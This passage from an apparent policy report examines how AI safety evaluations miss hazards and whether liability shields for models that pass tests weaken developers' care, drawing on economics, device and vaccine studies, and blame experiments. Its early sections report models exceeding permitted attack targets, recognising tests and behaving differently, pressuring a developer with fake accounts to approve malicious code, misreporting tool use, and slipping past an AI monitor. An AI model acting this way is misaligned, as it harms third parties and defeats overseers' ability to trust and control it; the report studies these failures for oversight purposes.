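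These cases also help check Anthropic's own evaluation of Mythos 5. In June, Anthropic had rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's, while warning that Mythos 5 sometimes acted recklessly in pursuit of a user's goal. After the incidents, staff built a simulated exercise that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and Opus 4.8 in 39%. Anthropic had known about this recklessness but badly underestimated it, because its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real.

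The automated tester was trying to provoke misconduct, and nobody knows how often users create such conditions, so the 82% does not predict how the model behaves in ordinary use. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly concluded that something about the situation was fake. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out an attack. It is assessing its own product, but it has also given METR, the non-profit evaluator, wide access for an independent investigation. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low", citing its greater uncertainty since the incidents.

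### Abilities the testers did not find

An evaluation can also underestimate what a model can do. The tasks may be too easy, the testers may have too little time, or the model may perform below its ability, as researchers have seen in experiments.

Before Anthropic released Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to find an upper limit to its abilities. METR could not find one, and the model solved some tasks that every public model METR had evaluated had failed. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, and it wanted more time, tests and information before it could be more confident.

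Evaluators with better access can still disagree with the developer about whether a model has passed. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

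### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently during the test, as Volkswagen's cars did, even if nobody designed it to. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records in every group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations.

Recognising a test makes the result wrong only if it changes what the model does. In its automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave almost no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it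 made the behaviour better or worse.

A model might behave better in an evaluation than after release because it suspects that someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nobody real will suffer. During testing by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models have behaved better in tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, users may not see the same improvement.

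Developers can make their tests more realistic. In OpenAI's simulated conversations, the model showed signs of recognising a test at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer of a model called Beam, reports that Beam mentioned being tested about as often in safety evaluations as in ordinary use, except in tests of whether users could talk it out of its safeguards. This comparison would miss any recognition that Beam did not put into words.

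### Short tests and long use

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked its intended target for about 1,800 actions and found the real company at action 1,816. A test that stopped after 1,000 actions would have recorded nothing wrong. The runs in Anthropic's four cases lasted 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic is now adapting its evaluations to cover thousands of steps.

Evaluations of chat models can also miss problems that appear after release. After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI admitted that it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time", according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum. Williams and Scurrell add that some harms, such as emotional dependence, build up over months, so a fixed set of test prompts cannot detect them.

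Williams and colleagues provide some evidence on the other side. They had the new model write only one reply in each conversation, and their early experiments with several replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts. However, they started from real conversations, so the model could see the earlier messages, whereas the warfarin developer's single questions came with no history. OpenAI's method might have caught the warfarin fault, but only if earlier users had mistyped their doses and the software that graded the replies had noticed the error.

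### Changes after the test

Developers keep changing a model's instructions, tools and safeguards after release. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, though the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI had adjusted its instructions to the models during those periods, which may explain part of the variation. An evaluation result can therefore go out of date even if the product's name stays the same.

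Small differences between the test environment and the product can also make forecasts less accurate. Some of OpenAI's models used a web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as if they had searched for something. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, their worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

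Repeating an evaluation after changing a model may not reveal the change's effect. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on exercises that taught it to accept when a task was impossible, and another version without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse in alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because staff found it much more usable. The company now thinks dropping the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's misconduct.

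Changes can also make a product safer than the tested model. Anthropic found that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, would have blocked all three attacks it studied in depth.

### Tests that changed a release

Evaluations have led developers to release models more cautiously. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. *Behold Mythos!* reports that in 2026 Anthropic initially gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners and sold the public a version with extra precautions. Public examples of a test stopping a release altogether are harder to find, perhaps because companies don't have to announce models they abandon.

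A test can be useful without accurately predicting a model's behaviour after release. If a model completes a dangerous task once, the testers know that it can. A failed attempt shows only that the model failed under those conditions, but a cautious developer can still add safeguards.

OpenAI's newer method also shows that better forecasts are possible. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is perfect. The method would have revealed the calculator trick before OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the first model to use it. But for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same, because many of them hardly changed.

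Outside evaluators can use a less accurate version of the method without OpenAI's private data. Forecasts based on a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

### Safety cases

Developers can also combine test results with monitoring in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a product is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe one for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause a disaster:

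1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the ways a novice might use the assistant.
2. A red team, whose job is to defeat the safeguards, tries to get the assistant to fulfil the requests, and the developer records how long this takes.
3. The developer estimates how many would-be attackers would put in that much effort, and so how much the assistant adds to the existing risk.
4. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below a limit it has set.
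5. After release, the red team keeps looking for weaknesses, and the developer must fix them or restrict access before the risk reaches the limit.

Clymer and colleagues list several assumptions the argument depends on. The requests must resemble those of real attackers, the red team must be more capable than the average novice, and the model must behave in the test as it does in use. The developer must also be able to respond in time, for example within a month.

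A court could find such a document more useful than a passing result alone, because the court would know what the developer had assumed. The warfarin developer would have had to write that single questions represent how patients use its model. Its auditor could have rejected that claim before release, and the family's lawyers could challenge it afterwards.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes numbered claims about what the company's models can do, how likely they are to misbehave and whether the company would catch them. One limitation it lists is that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

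A written argument can still be unsound. In May, METR (2026) judged that part of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Outside reviews also have limits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing.

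Monitoring can fail for the same reason as the test. Anthropic checked whether an AI monitor that reviews its models' activity after the fact would have caught the Mythos 5 attack. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5's stated reasoning led it to treat the internet as a simulation. When staff removed that reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%. A safety case that treats testing and monitoring as independent protections may therefore overstate the product's safety.

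Still, experience after release provides evidence that no earlier test can. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misconduct by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. By then, users had been exposed to whatever risk there was. Many companies do not plan to collect such evidence. Williams and Scurrell cite a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for surveillance after release.

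### What a developer can claim from a pass

A developer can truthfully claim that a particular version of its model, with particular tools and safeguards, failed in a given number of trials of a given kind. It should also say who chose the trials, whether the testers found the limits of the model's abilities, how often the model seemed to recognise the test, and what has changed since. Even with these details, the claim is much weaker than a claim that the model is safe.

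The number of trials limits the claim too. If a model never fails in n independent trials, its developer can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. If the warfarin developer's model had given no dangerous answers to its 2,000 questions, the true rate could still be as high as about 1,500 per million. That limit applies only if users ask similar questions in similar conditions. Rare disasters are even harder to rule out. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

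A developer could justify stronger claims by publishing its forecasts before each release and then comparing them with what happened, as Williams and colleagues recommend. After several releases, outsiders would know how far to trust the next forecast.

The warfarin developer could truthfully report its results on single questions, but it could not claim that the model was reliable for tracking tablets.

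## Does protection make firms stop at the test?

Safety evaluations miss some hazards, so users depend on developers to keep looking for dangers after a product passes. Critics of California's first liability shield predicted that protected developers would do only what their certificate required. Supporters of protection expect it to attract developers that would otherwise test less. Protection can have both effects, on different companies.

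### What liability adds to a standard

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, compared safety rules with lawsuits as ways of making firms careful. In the model, each firm can spend money to make an accident less likely, but some firms' accidents would do more harm than others'. Each firm knows how much harm it could do, while the regulator knows only how the amounts vary across firms. The regulator therefore has to set one standard for all of them, and the best one requires the care that suits a firm of average danger. Safer firms then spend too much and more dangerous ones too little.

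Liability lets the firm, which knows its own risks, decide how much care to take. But a firm will take too little care if it expects to pay for only part of the harm. If an accident does harm h, the firm has assets y, and the victims sue with probability q, the firm expects to pay q times the smaller of h and y. A firm with $60,000 in assets and an even chance of facing a lawsuit over $100,000 of harm expects to pay $30,000, so it takes only as much care as a $30,000 accident would justify.

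Combining a safety standard with liability usually works best. The standard makes the least careful firms do more, and liability pushes the more dangerous firms beyond it, so the regulator can set the standard lower than it would without lawsuits. In Shavell's numerical example, firms could do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and a regulator acting alone should make each of them spend $86.12 on care. If firms have $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time, the standard should drop to $70. Liability then leads every firm that could do more than about $13,000 of harm to spend more than the standard requires. If firms have only $60,000 in assets and victims sue half the time, the standard should go back up to $86.12, because liability no longer leads any firm to spend more than that.

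A shield removes liability from this combination. In the model, that does no harm where lawsuits were too weak to push any firm beyond the standard. It does the most harm where firms can pay damages, victims do sue and the regulator knows much less than the firms. Shavell thought American law roughly fitted the theory, because firms that comply with safety rules generally remain liable. But he warned against reading too much into this.

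Shavell's companion article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), lists four things that should decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether firms can pay for the harm they do, whether victims will sue, and what each method costs to run. AI developers know their own models better than any regulator, which favours liability. But the second and third factors favour regulation, because a catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns and a patient may never learn that a chat model caused an overdose.

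Developers complain that they cannot tell in advance how much testing a court will consider enough. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen found that negligence liability alone works badly under such uncertainty, and that a safety standard can correct the problem. They too concluded that the standard should be lower than a regulator would set if there were no liability. Their result supports giving developers a clear standard, but not ending liability for those who meet it.

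### Effort moves to what is measured

Lawsuits are only one reason firms might neglect untested hazards. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied people with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores will spend more time on what the test covers and less on encouraging curiosity, and a bigger bonus will shift more of their time. A school may therefore do better to pay a fixed salary, even if the scores are accurate and teachers respond strongly to bonuses.

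A liability shield gives firms a large reward for passing a test, which can draw effort away from other safety work. An engineer who spends a month preparing a model for its evaluation cannot spend that month reading users' complaints. Effort can shift this way even without a legal reward. Carmakers strengthened the driver's side first for crash tests, although passengers could still sue them.

The effect is weaker when the same work reduces both kinds of hazard. If the warfarin developer had prepared for single medical questions by teaching its model to check every figure against a drug database, the model might also have caught the wrong tablet strength in a long conversation. Training the model only on questions like those in the evaluation would not have made long conversations any safer.

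### The effect of a shield in numbers

Suppose a model will cause $100 million of harm if its developer does nothing. Hazards that the evaluation covers account for $40 million of this, and the developer can spend $10 million to cut that to $4 million and pass. Hazards outside the evaluation account for the other $60 million, and the developer can spend $20 million to cut that to $15 million. The developer cares only about money, and it pays only a share p of whatever harm occurs, because some victims never sue and others cannot prove their case.

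Without a shield, spending $10 million on the tested hazards prevents $36 million of harm and saves the developer $36p million, so it is worthwhile for the developer if p is above 10/36, or about 0.28. Spending $20 million on the untested hazards saves the developer $45p million, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 20/45, or about 0.44.

Now suppose that a pass removes all liability. The developer can spend $10 million on the test to avoid $100p million in liability, so it will take the test whenever p is above 0.10. Once it has passed, spending another $20 million on untested hazards would save it nothing, however large p is.

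The table gives the total cost to society, which is the developer's spending plus the harm that remains. The last column covers the case where the government makes every developer pass the test and keeps liability in place.

| Share of harm the developer pays (p) | No shield | Shield for a pass | Compulsory test, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | $100 million | $100 million | $74 million |
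| 0.10 to 0.28 | $100 million | $74 million | $74 million |
| 0.28 to 0.44 | $74 million | $74 million | $74 million |
| Above 0.44 | $49 million | $74 million | $49 million |

The shield helps when liability is weak, because it leads a developer that would otherwise have done nothing to address the tested hazards. When liability is strong, the developer would have addressed every hazard without the shield but addresses only the tested ones with it, so the shield does harm. When the strength of liability is between 0.28 and 0.44, the shield doesn't change how safe the model is, but victims lose their compensation.

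When liability is weak, the shield can leave even the victims better off. If p is 0.2, they suffer $100 million of harm without the shield and recover $20 million, for an uncompensated loss of $80 million. With the shield they recover nothing, but they suffer only $64 million of harm. If p is 0.5, the shield raises their uncompensated loss from $9.5 million to $64 million.

In this example, a compulsory test does at least as well as a shield at every value of p. This is Shavell's case for using both methods, and it supports Illinois's decision to require audits rather than adopt the safe harbour that legislators there had considered. The argument assumes that the government can enforce the test and that there are enough competent people to run it.

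It also assumes that the developer releases the model regardless of the law. Suppose instead that p is 0.5 and the developer would earn $25 million before paying for safety and claims. Without a shield, it would have to spend $30 million on safety and expect to pay $9.5 million in claims, so it would withdraw the model, even if the test were compulsory. With a shield, it would spend $10 million on safety and release the model. If the model's total value to the developer and its users is $120 million, society gains $46 million from the shield. If the total value is only $60 million, the model does more harm than good, and the shield keeps it on the market.

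A narrower shield, covering only the hazards in the test, would preserve the developer's reasons to deal with other hazards. But it would add little incentive to take the test. The developer would take it if p were above 0.25, compared with 0.28 without a shield. Most of a broad shield's value to the developer comes from protection against claims over hazards the test doesn't cover.

Developers also lose customers when their products hurt people, and a shield does not prevent that. If each dollar of harm cost the developer another 20 cents in lost business, it would have more reason to be careful under any rule. The shield would then help only if p were between about 0.03 and 0.08, and it would start to do harm once p reached 0.24. If lost business alone cost the developer more than 44 cents per dollar of harm, it would deal with the untested hazards even with a shield.

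The sums show which facts matter, but not the value of p for any real developer. That value is probably very different for a developer whose model gives a hospital doctor a wrong dose, where records exist, than for one whose model slowly worsens a lonely user's depression.

### Medical devices that gained protection

The U.S. Supreme Court's 2008 ruling in *Riegel* protected makers of fully approved medical devices from most design claims but not makers of 510(k) devices, so economists can compare the two groups.

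Gentry and McMichael (2020) found in *Responses to Liability Immunization* that approvals rose in high-risk product categories relative to low-risk ones after the ruling. Doctors also changed how they used devices, which fits the idea that some liability had moved to them from manufacturers. Companies evidently noticed the protection, but the rise in approvals could mean that they had become less careful, or that patients were getting useful treatments that fear of lawsuits had kept off the market.

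In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. They focused on mass litigation, in which federal courts group many similar claims, and counted about 215,000 such claims against 16 of the companies. After *Riegel*, litigation over fully approved devices fell relative to litigation over high-risk 510(k) devices.

They also found that a company was about 40% less likely to submit a new device of the same type to the FDA while it was being sued, which typically lasted about seven years. Competitors' submissions of that type of device fell about half as much. Submissions recovered after the litigation ended, and the slowdown did not spread to other kinds of device. Some firms may have been waiting because a redesign could be used as evidence that the old design was defective.

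The devices that companies introduced during and after litigation seem to have been safer. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems reported with them, and a larger share of the companies' patents concerned safety while the lawsuits lasted. But Galasso and Luo had no figures for how often doctors used each device, and doctors may have kept the sickest patients away from products in the news. If the result is right, a ruling that prevents lawsuits also removes an incentive for companies to make safer devices. This is an inference, because Galasso and Luo did not separately test whether the protected devices became more dangerous after 2008.

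They also found that public reports of device problems made litigation more likely, but additional hidden reports did not. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let makers of about 100 types of device send some problem reports to a database that the public could not see, which received 5.8 million reports. Evidence of an AI model's mistakes is often hidden too, so p may be low for many AI harms unless developers have to disclose incidents. The worked example favours a shield when p is low, but disclosure would raise p without a shield.

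### Medical devices that lost protection

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied the reverse change. In 1996 and 1998, the FDA moved many established, low-risk products, such as ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I. Their makers no longer needed 510(k) clearance, but they also lost the legal defence that clearance had often given them. Rogers compared problem reports for these products before and after the change with reports for similar products whose class stayed the same.

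After the FDA's review ended, hospitalisations fell by 61–71% relative to the comparison group. Deaths seem to have fallen too, though each type of device had averaged only about one every five years. The chance that at least one patent in a given year mentioned safety roughly doubled. If the review had been the main thing keeping these devices safe, they should have become more dangerous without it.

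Rogers thinks liability explains the improvement and offers two further comparisons as evidence. Large companies, which have more to lose in court, improved more than small ones, which can escape a big judgment through bankruptcy. When the FDA moved more than 200 other device types to Class I in 2015, their makers gained new competitors but faced about the same liability, because courts had already removed most of their protection. The safety of those devices did not measurably change.

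The study is the best available evidence that liability makes firms do more than an official review requires, but its timing makes it hard to interpret. The *Lohr* ruling of 1996 weakened the legal protection of devices that stayed in Class II, so many of the products reclassified in 1998 had probably already lost much of that protection. The FDA's main database also began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, which may account for part of the immediate fall. Rogers found that reports from other sources, unaffected by that change, fell as well. Most of the figures are incident counts that are not adjusted for how often people used the devices, although the result held for 15 device types with usage data.

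Rogers also estimated that moving a type of device to Class I made it safer only if that type had existed for more than about 63 years. Engineers may not yet know how newer products fail, so a company that wants to avoid lawsuits may not know what to fix. Chat models are far younger than 63 years, so the result may support keeping both tests and liability for AI, since developers need tests to discover the dangers and liability to make them act on what they find.

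Rogers also looked at riskier devices that moved from Class III to Class II, where makers kept their legal protection but faced a less demanding review. Serious incidents showed no consistent change. Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which responded to an earlier version of the study, described these results as "mixed signs, somewhat noisy".

### Vaccines after 1986

In the early 1980s, American parents sued over neurological illnesses they blamed on the whooping cough component of the combined DTP vaccine. Congress responded with a law in 1986. From October 1988, people with such claims had to apply to a compensation fund before they could sue a manufacturer, and the law limited what they could sue for afterwards.

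Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2010), in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, argued that protection from liability can be efficient when the FDA already demands more safety than lawsuits would. In that case, liability acts like a tax. It raises the price without making the product safer, so fewer people are protected by the product. Shavell's model gives the same result when a strict standard is combined with weak liability.

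Vaccine prices fit this argument. Until the lawsuits began, DTP cost almost the same as DT, a similar vaccine without the whooping cough component. By 1986, the difference between their prices suggested that liability made up nearly 96% of DTP's price. After the fund opened, DTP's pre-tax price fell by 34%, from $11.78 to $7.73 in 2008 dollars, while DT's price rose slightly.

The evidence on safety is much weaker. Philipson and colleagues compared reports of medical problems after vaccination for five childhood vaccines introduced before the fund and eight introduced after it. The older vaccines averaged 15.4 reports per 100,000 doses and the newer ones 9.28, but with so few vaccines the difference could easily be due to chance. Anyone can submit such a report without showing that the vaccine caused the problem. Philipson and colleagues also estimated the number of doses from how many children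 were the right age, whether or not they had been vaccinated.

These rates may be a poor measure of safety. The DTP vaccine was replaced by a safer version, DTaP, yet in the study's figures DTaP has 8.43 reports per 100,000 doses, compared with 4.35 for DTP.

DeLong (2017), in *Is "Delitigation" Associated with a Change in Product Safety?*, reached the opposite conclusion from national and state data. Vaccines licensed after the law had a significantly higher incidence of adverse events than those licensed before it. DeLong used a statistical method that separates the part of a difference between two groups that their measured characteristics explain from the part they do not, and attributed the difference to the law. But the vaccines in the later group are also newer, and doctors and parents may report problems with a new vaccine more readily than with a familiar one. The two studies do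 not settle whether protection changed how carefully manufacturers worked, and neither measures how safe vaccines are overall.

Investors valued the protection. DeLong (2018) found in *Can 'delitigation' transform an industry?* that the average stock market return when a company licensed a new vaccine was higher after the law than before. Returns to drug companies that made no vaccines stayed the same. This supports the claim that protection draws firms into a market, but it does not show what they do about safety once there.

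The case for protecting vaccine makers also doesn't transfer easily to AI. The FDA requires a manufacturer to run clinical trials under its supervision before it approves a vaccine, and Philipson and colleagues note that companies seldom do more trials than the agency demands. An AI developer that meets its own criteria has not faced a standard like that, so lawsuits could still push it to do much more.

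### Shields that apply in one state

Michigan gave drug makers immunity in 1995 and later repealed it, but the immunity is unlikely to have changed how they designed or tested drugs. A drug maker sells the same pill in every state, so if about 3% of its customers live in Michigan, immunity there removes only about 3% of its expected liability. Comparing Michigan before and after these changes could therefore teach researchers more about what injured patients lost than about how careful manufacturers were.

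The same difficulty will affect studies of state AI laws, because most developers offer one model to the whole country. In the worked example, if a developer with p at 0.6 gained complete protection in a state with a tenth of its users, it would still pay for 54% of the harm overall and would still deal with the untested hazards. A finding that one state's shield did no damage would therefore be weak evidence about the effects of a federal one.

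Some states protect companies that followed a recognised security framework from certain claims after a data breach. These laws are closer to the AI proposals, because they reward a company for following a procedure. Researchers could compare breaches at protected companies with breaches at similar companies elsewhere. They would have to allow for the likelihood that companies that adopt a framework were already more careful. They should look especially at kinds of attack that the framework does not mention.

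### A trial with AI developers

None of these studies measured how much work AI developers do on untested hazards, but a trial could do so directly. A public body would write two sets of tests for the same kind of product, publish one as the standard, and keep the other secret. The secret set would cover foreseeable hazards that the published one leaves out, such as those that arise in long conversations if the standard contains only single questions.

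The body would then randomly divide willing developers into two groups. Both could take the published test, but only one group would receive legal protection for passing. A public fund would have to compensate anyone who lost a claim because of that protection, since nobody should go without compensation because of a random assignment. For two years, the body would record which developers took the test, how their models did on both sets, and how quickly they fixed faults that users reported.

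If the offer of protection attracted many more developers and their models improved on both the published and secret sets, supporters would have a strong case. If models improved on the published set but got worse on the secret one, protection would be making firms stop at the test. The comparison should include developers that never took the test, because protection might do good mainly by attracting firms that would otherwise have done nothing.

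Like the experiment on AI evaluators, this trial would probably have to rely on small developers. Small firms can pay for less of the harm they cause, so both the worked example and Rogers's results suggest that liability does less to make them careful. A shield could therefore look harmless or even helpful in the trial but still make the largest developers less careful.

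## Do people and courts blame less when a test was passed?

Passing a test can shield a company in practice only if jurors, judges or customers blame the company less because its product passed. In experiments, people tend to judge someone less harshly for acting through an intermediary. But jurors have punished companies harshly for studying a danger, and people suing OpenAI have used its testing against it.

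### Experiments on shifting blame

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) had students in Zurich play for real money in groups of four. Player A could share 20 points equally or split them unfairly, with nine each for A and B and one each for the other two players. In some sessions, A could also hand the choice to B. Afterwards, one of the other two players could give up a point to take up to seven points from the rest of the group.

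When A chose the unfair split directly, the punishers took an average of 4.27 points from A. When A handed over the choice and B picked the unfair split, the punishers took 1.31 points from A and 3.96 from B. The two players together lost about the same amount either way, so the blame moved from A to B. Many players seem to have expected this. Only 17% delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when somebody could. In a version with ten rounds, the punishers continued to spare A, and players in A's position delegated more often in the later rounds.

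An auditor has less power than B, because the developer still decides whether to release the model. In another version, A could leave the choice to a computerised die, which everyone knew had a 40% chance of picking the unfair split. When the die picked that split, the punishers partly excused A, taking 2.98 points from A compared with 4.64 when A chose it directly.

In an experiment reported in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, Coffman (2011) let one player either divide $10 with a poorer player or sell the right to divide it. A buyer who had paid the full $10 could give the poorer player something only at a loss. Observers took an average of $5.22 from players who kept all $10 and $4.30 from players who sold the right for $10, a drop of about 18%. The drop also appeared among the 46 of 64 participants who expected a sale to make the outcome less equal. But it disappeared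 when the first player made only $7, and there was no clear drop in a variant where players took money instead of keeping it.

People can also be blamed for harm they could not have prevented. Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, found that punishers blamed an intermediary who could choose only between two unfair outcomes, and were more lenient toward the person who had put the intermediary in that position. An AI evaluator who cannot add tests could be blamed in the same way, a role known as a moral crumple zone.

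However, using someone else to announce an unfair decision can backfire. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision-maker or a spokesperson announce how money would be divided. When there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson announced an unfair decision. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the news.

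These games involved small sums of money and no injuries, safety tests or AI systems, so they give only a rough idea of how a certificate would affect blame. A closer experiment would give mock jurors the warfarin case and vary whether an auditor had approved the model and whether the audit had included long conversations. If approval reduced blame by the same amount whether or not the audit had included them, the jurors would be reacting to the certificate and ignoring what the audit had covered.

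### Jurors and companies that studied a danger

A company's safety work can also make jurors angrier. In *Corporate risk analysis*, the economist Viscusi asked almost 500 people eligible for jury service whether to award punitive damages against a carmaker that had decided against a safer electrical system. The change would have cost $40 million and prevented ten expected deaths. Courts had already awarded victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Different groups read different accounts of what the company had done before its decision. Viscusi (2015) summarises the results in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*.

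| What the company had done | Median punitive award |
|---|---|
| No analysis, because it did not think the risk was significant | $1 million |
| Compared the cost with the deaths, valuing each life at $800,000 | $3.5 million |
| Made the same comparison with the regulators' value of $3 million | $10 million |

When the company had done no analysis, 85% of participants favoured punitive damages, and a careful analysis did not lower that share. The safer design would have cost $4 million for each life saved, more than regulators then considered worthwhile. The company that followed the regulators' method therefore got the largest penalty for a decision that the method supported. Viscusi suspects that participants treated the $3 million as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it. MacCoun replied in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that the result was unsurprising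 after the Ford Pinto controversy.

A passed test differs from these analyses because a developer with a pass can say that its tests found nothing unacceptable, whereas the carmaker in Viscusi's experiment had calculated how many people a danger would kill and left it in place. Still, the experiment suggests that a good safety record gives limited protection. Participants in the group that read about no analysis learned that the car had one of the best safety records in its class, but most still wanted to punish its maker.

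Real juries have reacted similarly. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors (GM) to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after six people were severely burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. The judge later cut this to about $1.1 billion. The victims' lawyers had a 1973 memo in which an engineer estimated that preventing fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car, less than the $8.59 it would have cost to move the fuel tank. But the memo valued a life at only $200,000. Viscusi calculates that with a more realistic value, moving the tank would have been worth about $77 per car, so the jurors had good reason to object to GM's decision as well as to the memo.

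### Judges who accept procedures at face value

Judges may be more easily swayed by formal procedures than jurors are. American laws against employment discrimination did not require employers to adopt particular procedures, but employers introduced anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and formal evaluations, many of which did little to prevent discrimination. *When Organizations Rule* (2011), by the sociologist Lauren Edelman and colleagues, examined whether judges had come to treat the mere existence of these procedures as evidence of fair treatment.

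Edelman and colleagues took a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Law students with at least 100 hours of training read each opinion and recorded whether it showed judicial deference, meaning that the judge had relied on a procedure without seriously asking whether it worked. In trial courts, deference appeared in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In appeal courts, it rose from none before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

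*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes a New York case in which an employee claimed that her supervisor had harassed her. The company's policy told her to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The judge acknowledged the problem with reporting but ruled for the company, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

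Krieger and colleagues then used the same sample to see which side won. Each procedure that a judge accepted without scrutiny was associated with a fall of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. The fall was only slightly larger, about 70%, for procedures that judges had examined and found adequate.

Some judges may have decided for the employer on other grounds and mentioned its procedures afterwards. Krieger and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they doubt it explains the whole pattern. The association held when they compared opinions by the same judge, and it was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees slightly more. It also held in rulings on whether to end a case before trial, where judges must not draw inferences against the employee.

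The sample could not include cases that never reached a judge. Krieger and colleagues suggest that lawyers may discourage employees who have not used the company's grievance procedure from suing.

### Could AI safety frameworks set the standard of care?

In 1998, the US Supreme Court held that an employer can defend itself against some harassment claims by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures it offered. This meant that policies employers had adopted voluntarily could help defeat a claim.

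Something similar could happen with AI developers' safety frameworks. Leading developers wrote these frameworks before any law required it, and legislators have since begun to build on them. For example, Maryland's bill would judge a developer partly by "industry best practices". If courts did the same when deciding what counts as reasonable care, the largest developers would help write the standard used to judge their own conduct.

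Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when employees had little power and when the judge had to rule on something nobody could observe, such as an employer's motive. The warfarin family would be in a similar position, because they are suing a large company and the judge cannot see how it trained the model or why it dropped a test. A judge who struggles to follow the technical evidence may be tempted to rely on the existence of a framework and an auditor's signature.

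But in injury cases, courts have been willing since *The T.J. Hooper* to find that an entire industry took too little care. If the case gets past the judge, a jury will usually decide it, and jurors may be less impressed by formal procedures. A framework can also hurt the company that wrote it, because claimants will point to any promise it broke.

The frameworks deal mostly with catastrophes, so a judge who read one closely would find little about medication. Researchers could check whether judges read them closely by coding opinions in AI cases, as Edelman and colleagues did with employment cases. For each opinion that mentions an evaluation, they would record whether the judge asked which hazards it covered, who chose the tests and which version of the model passed.

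### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Developers have been sued despite their safety work. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT, which he had talked to for months, encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to release GPT-4o ahead of a competing Google product.

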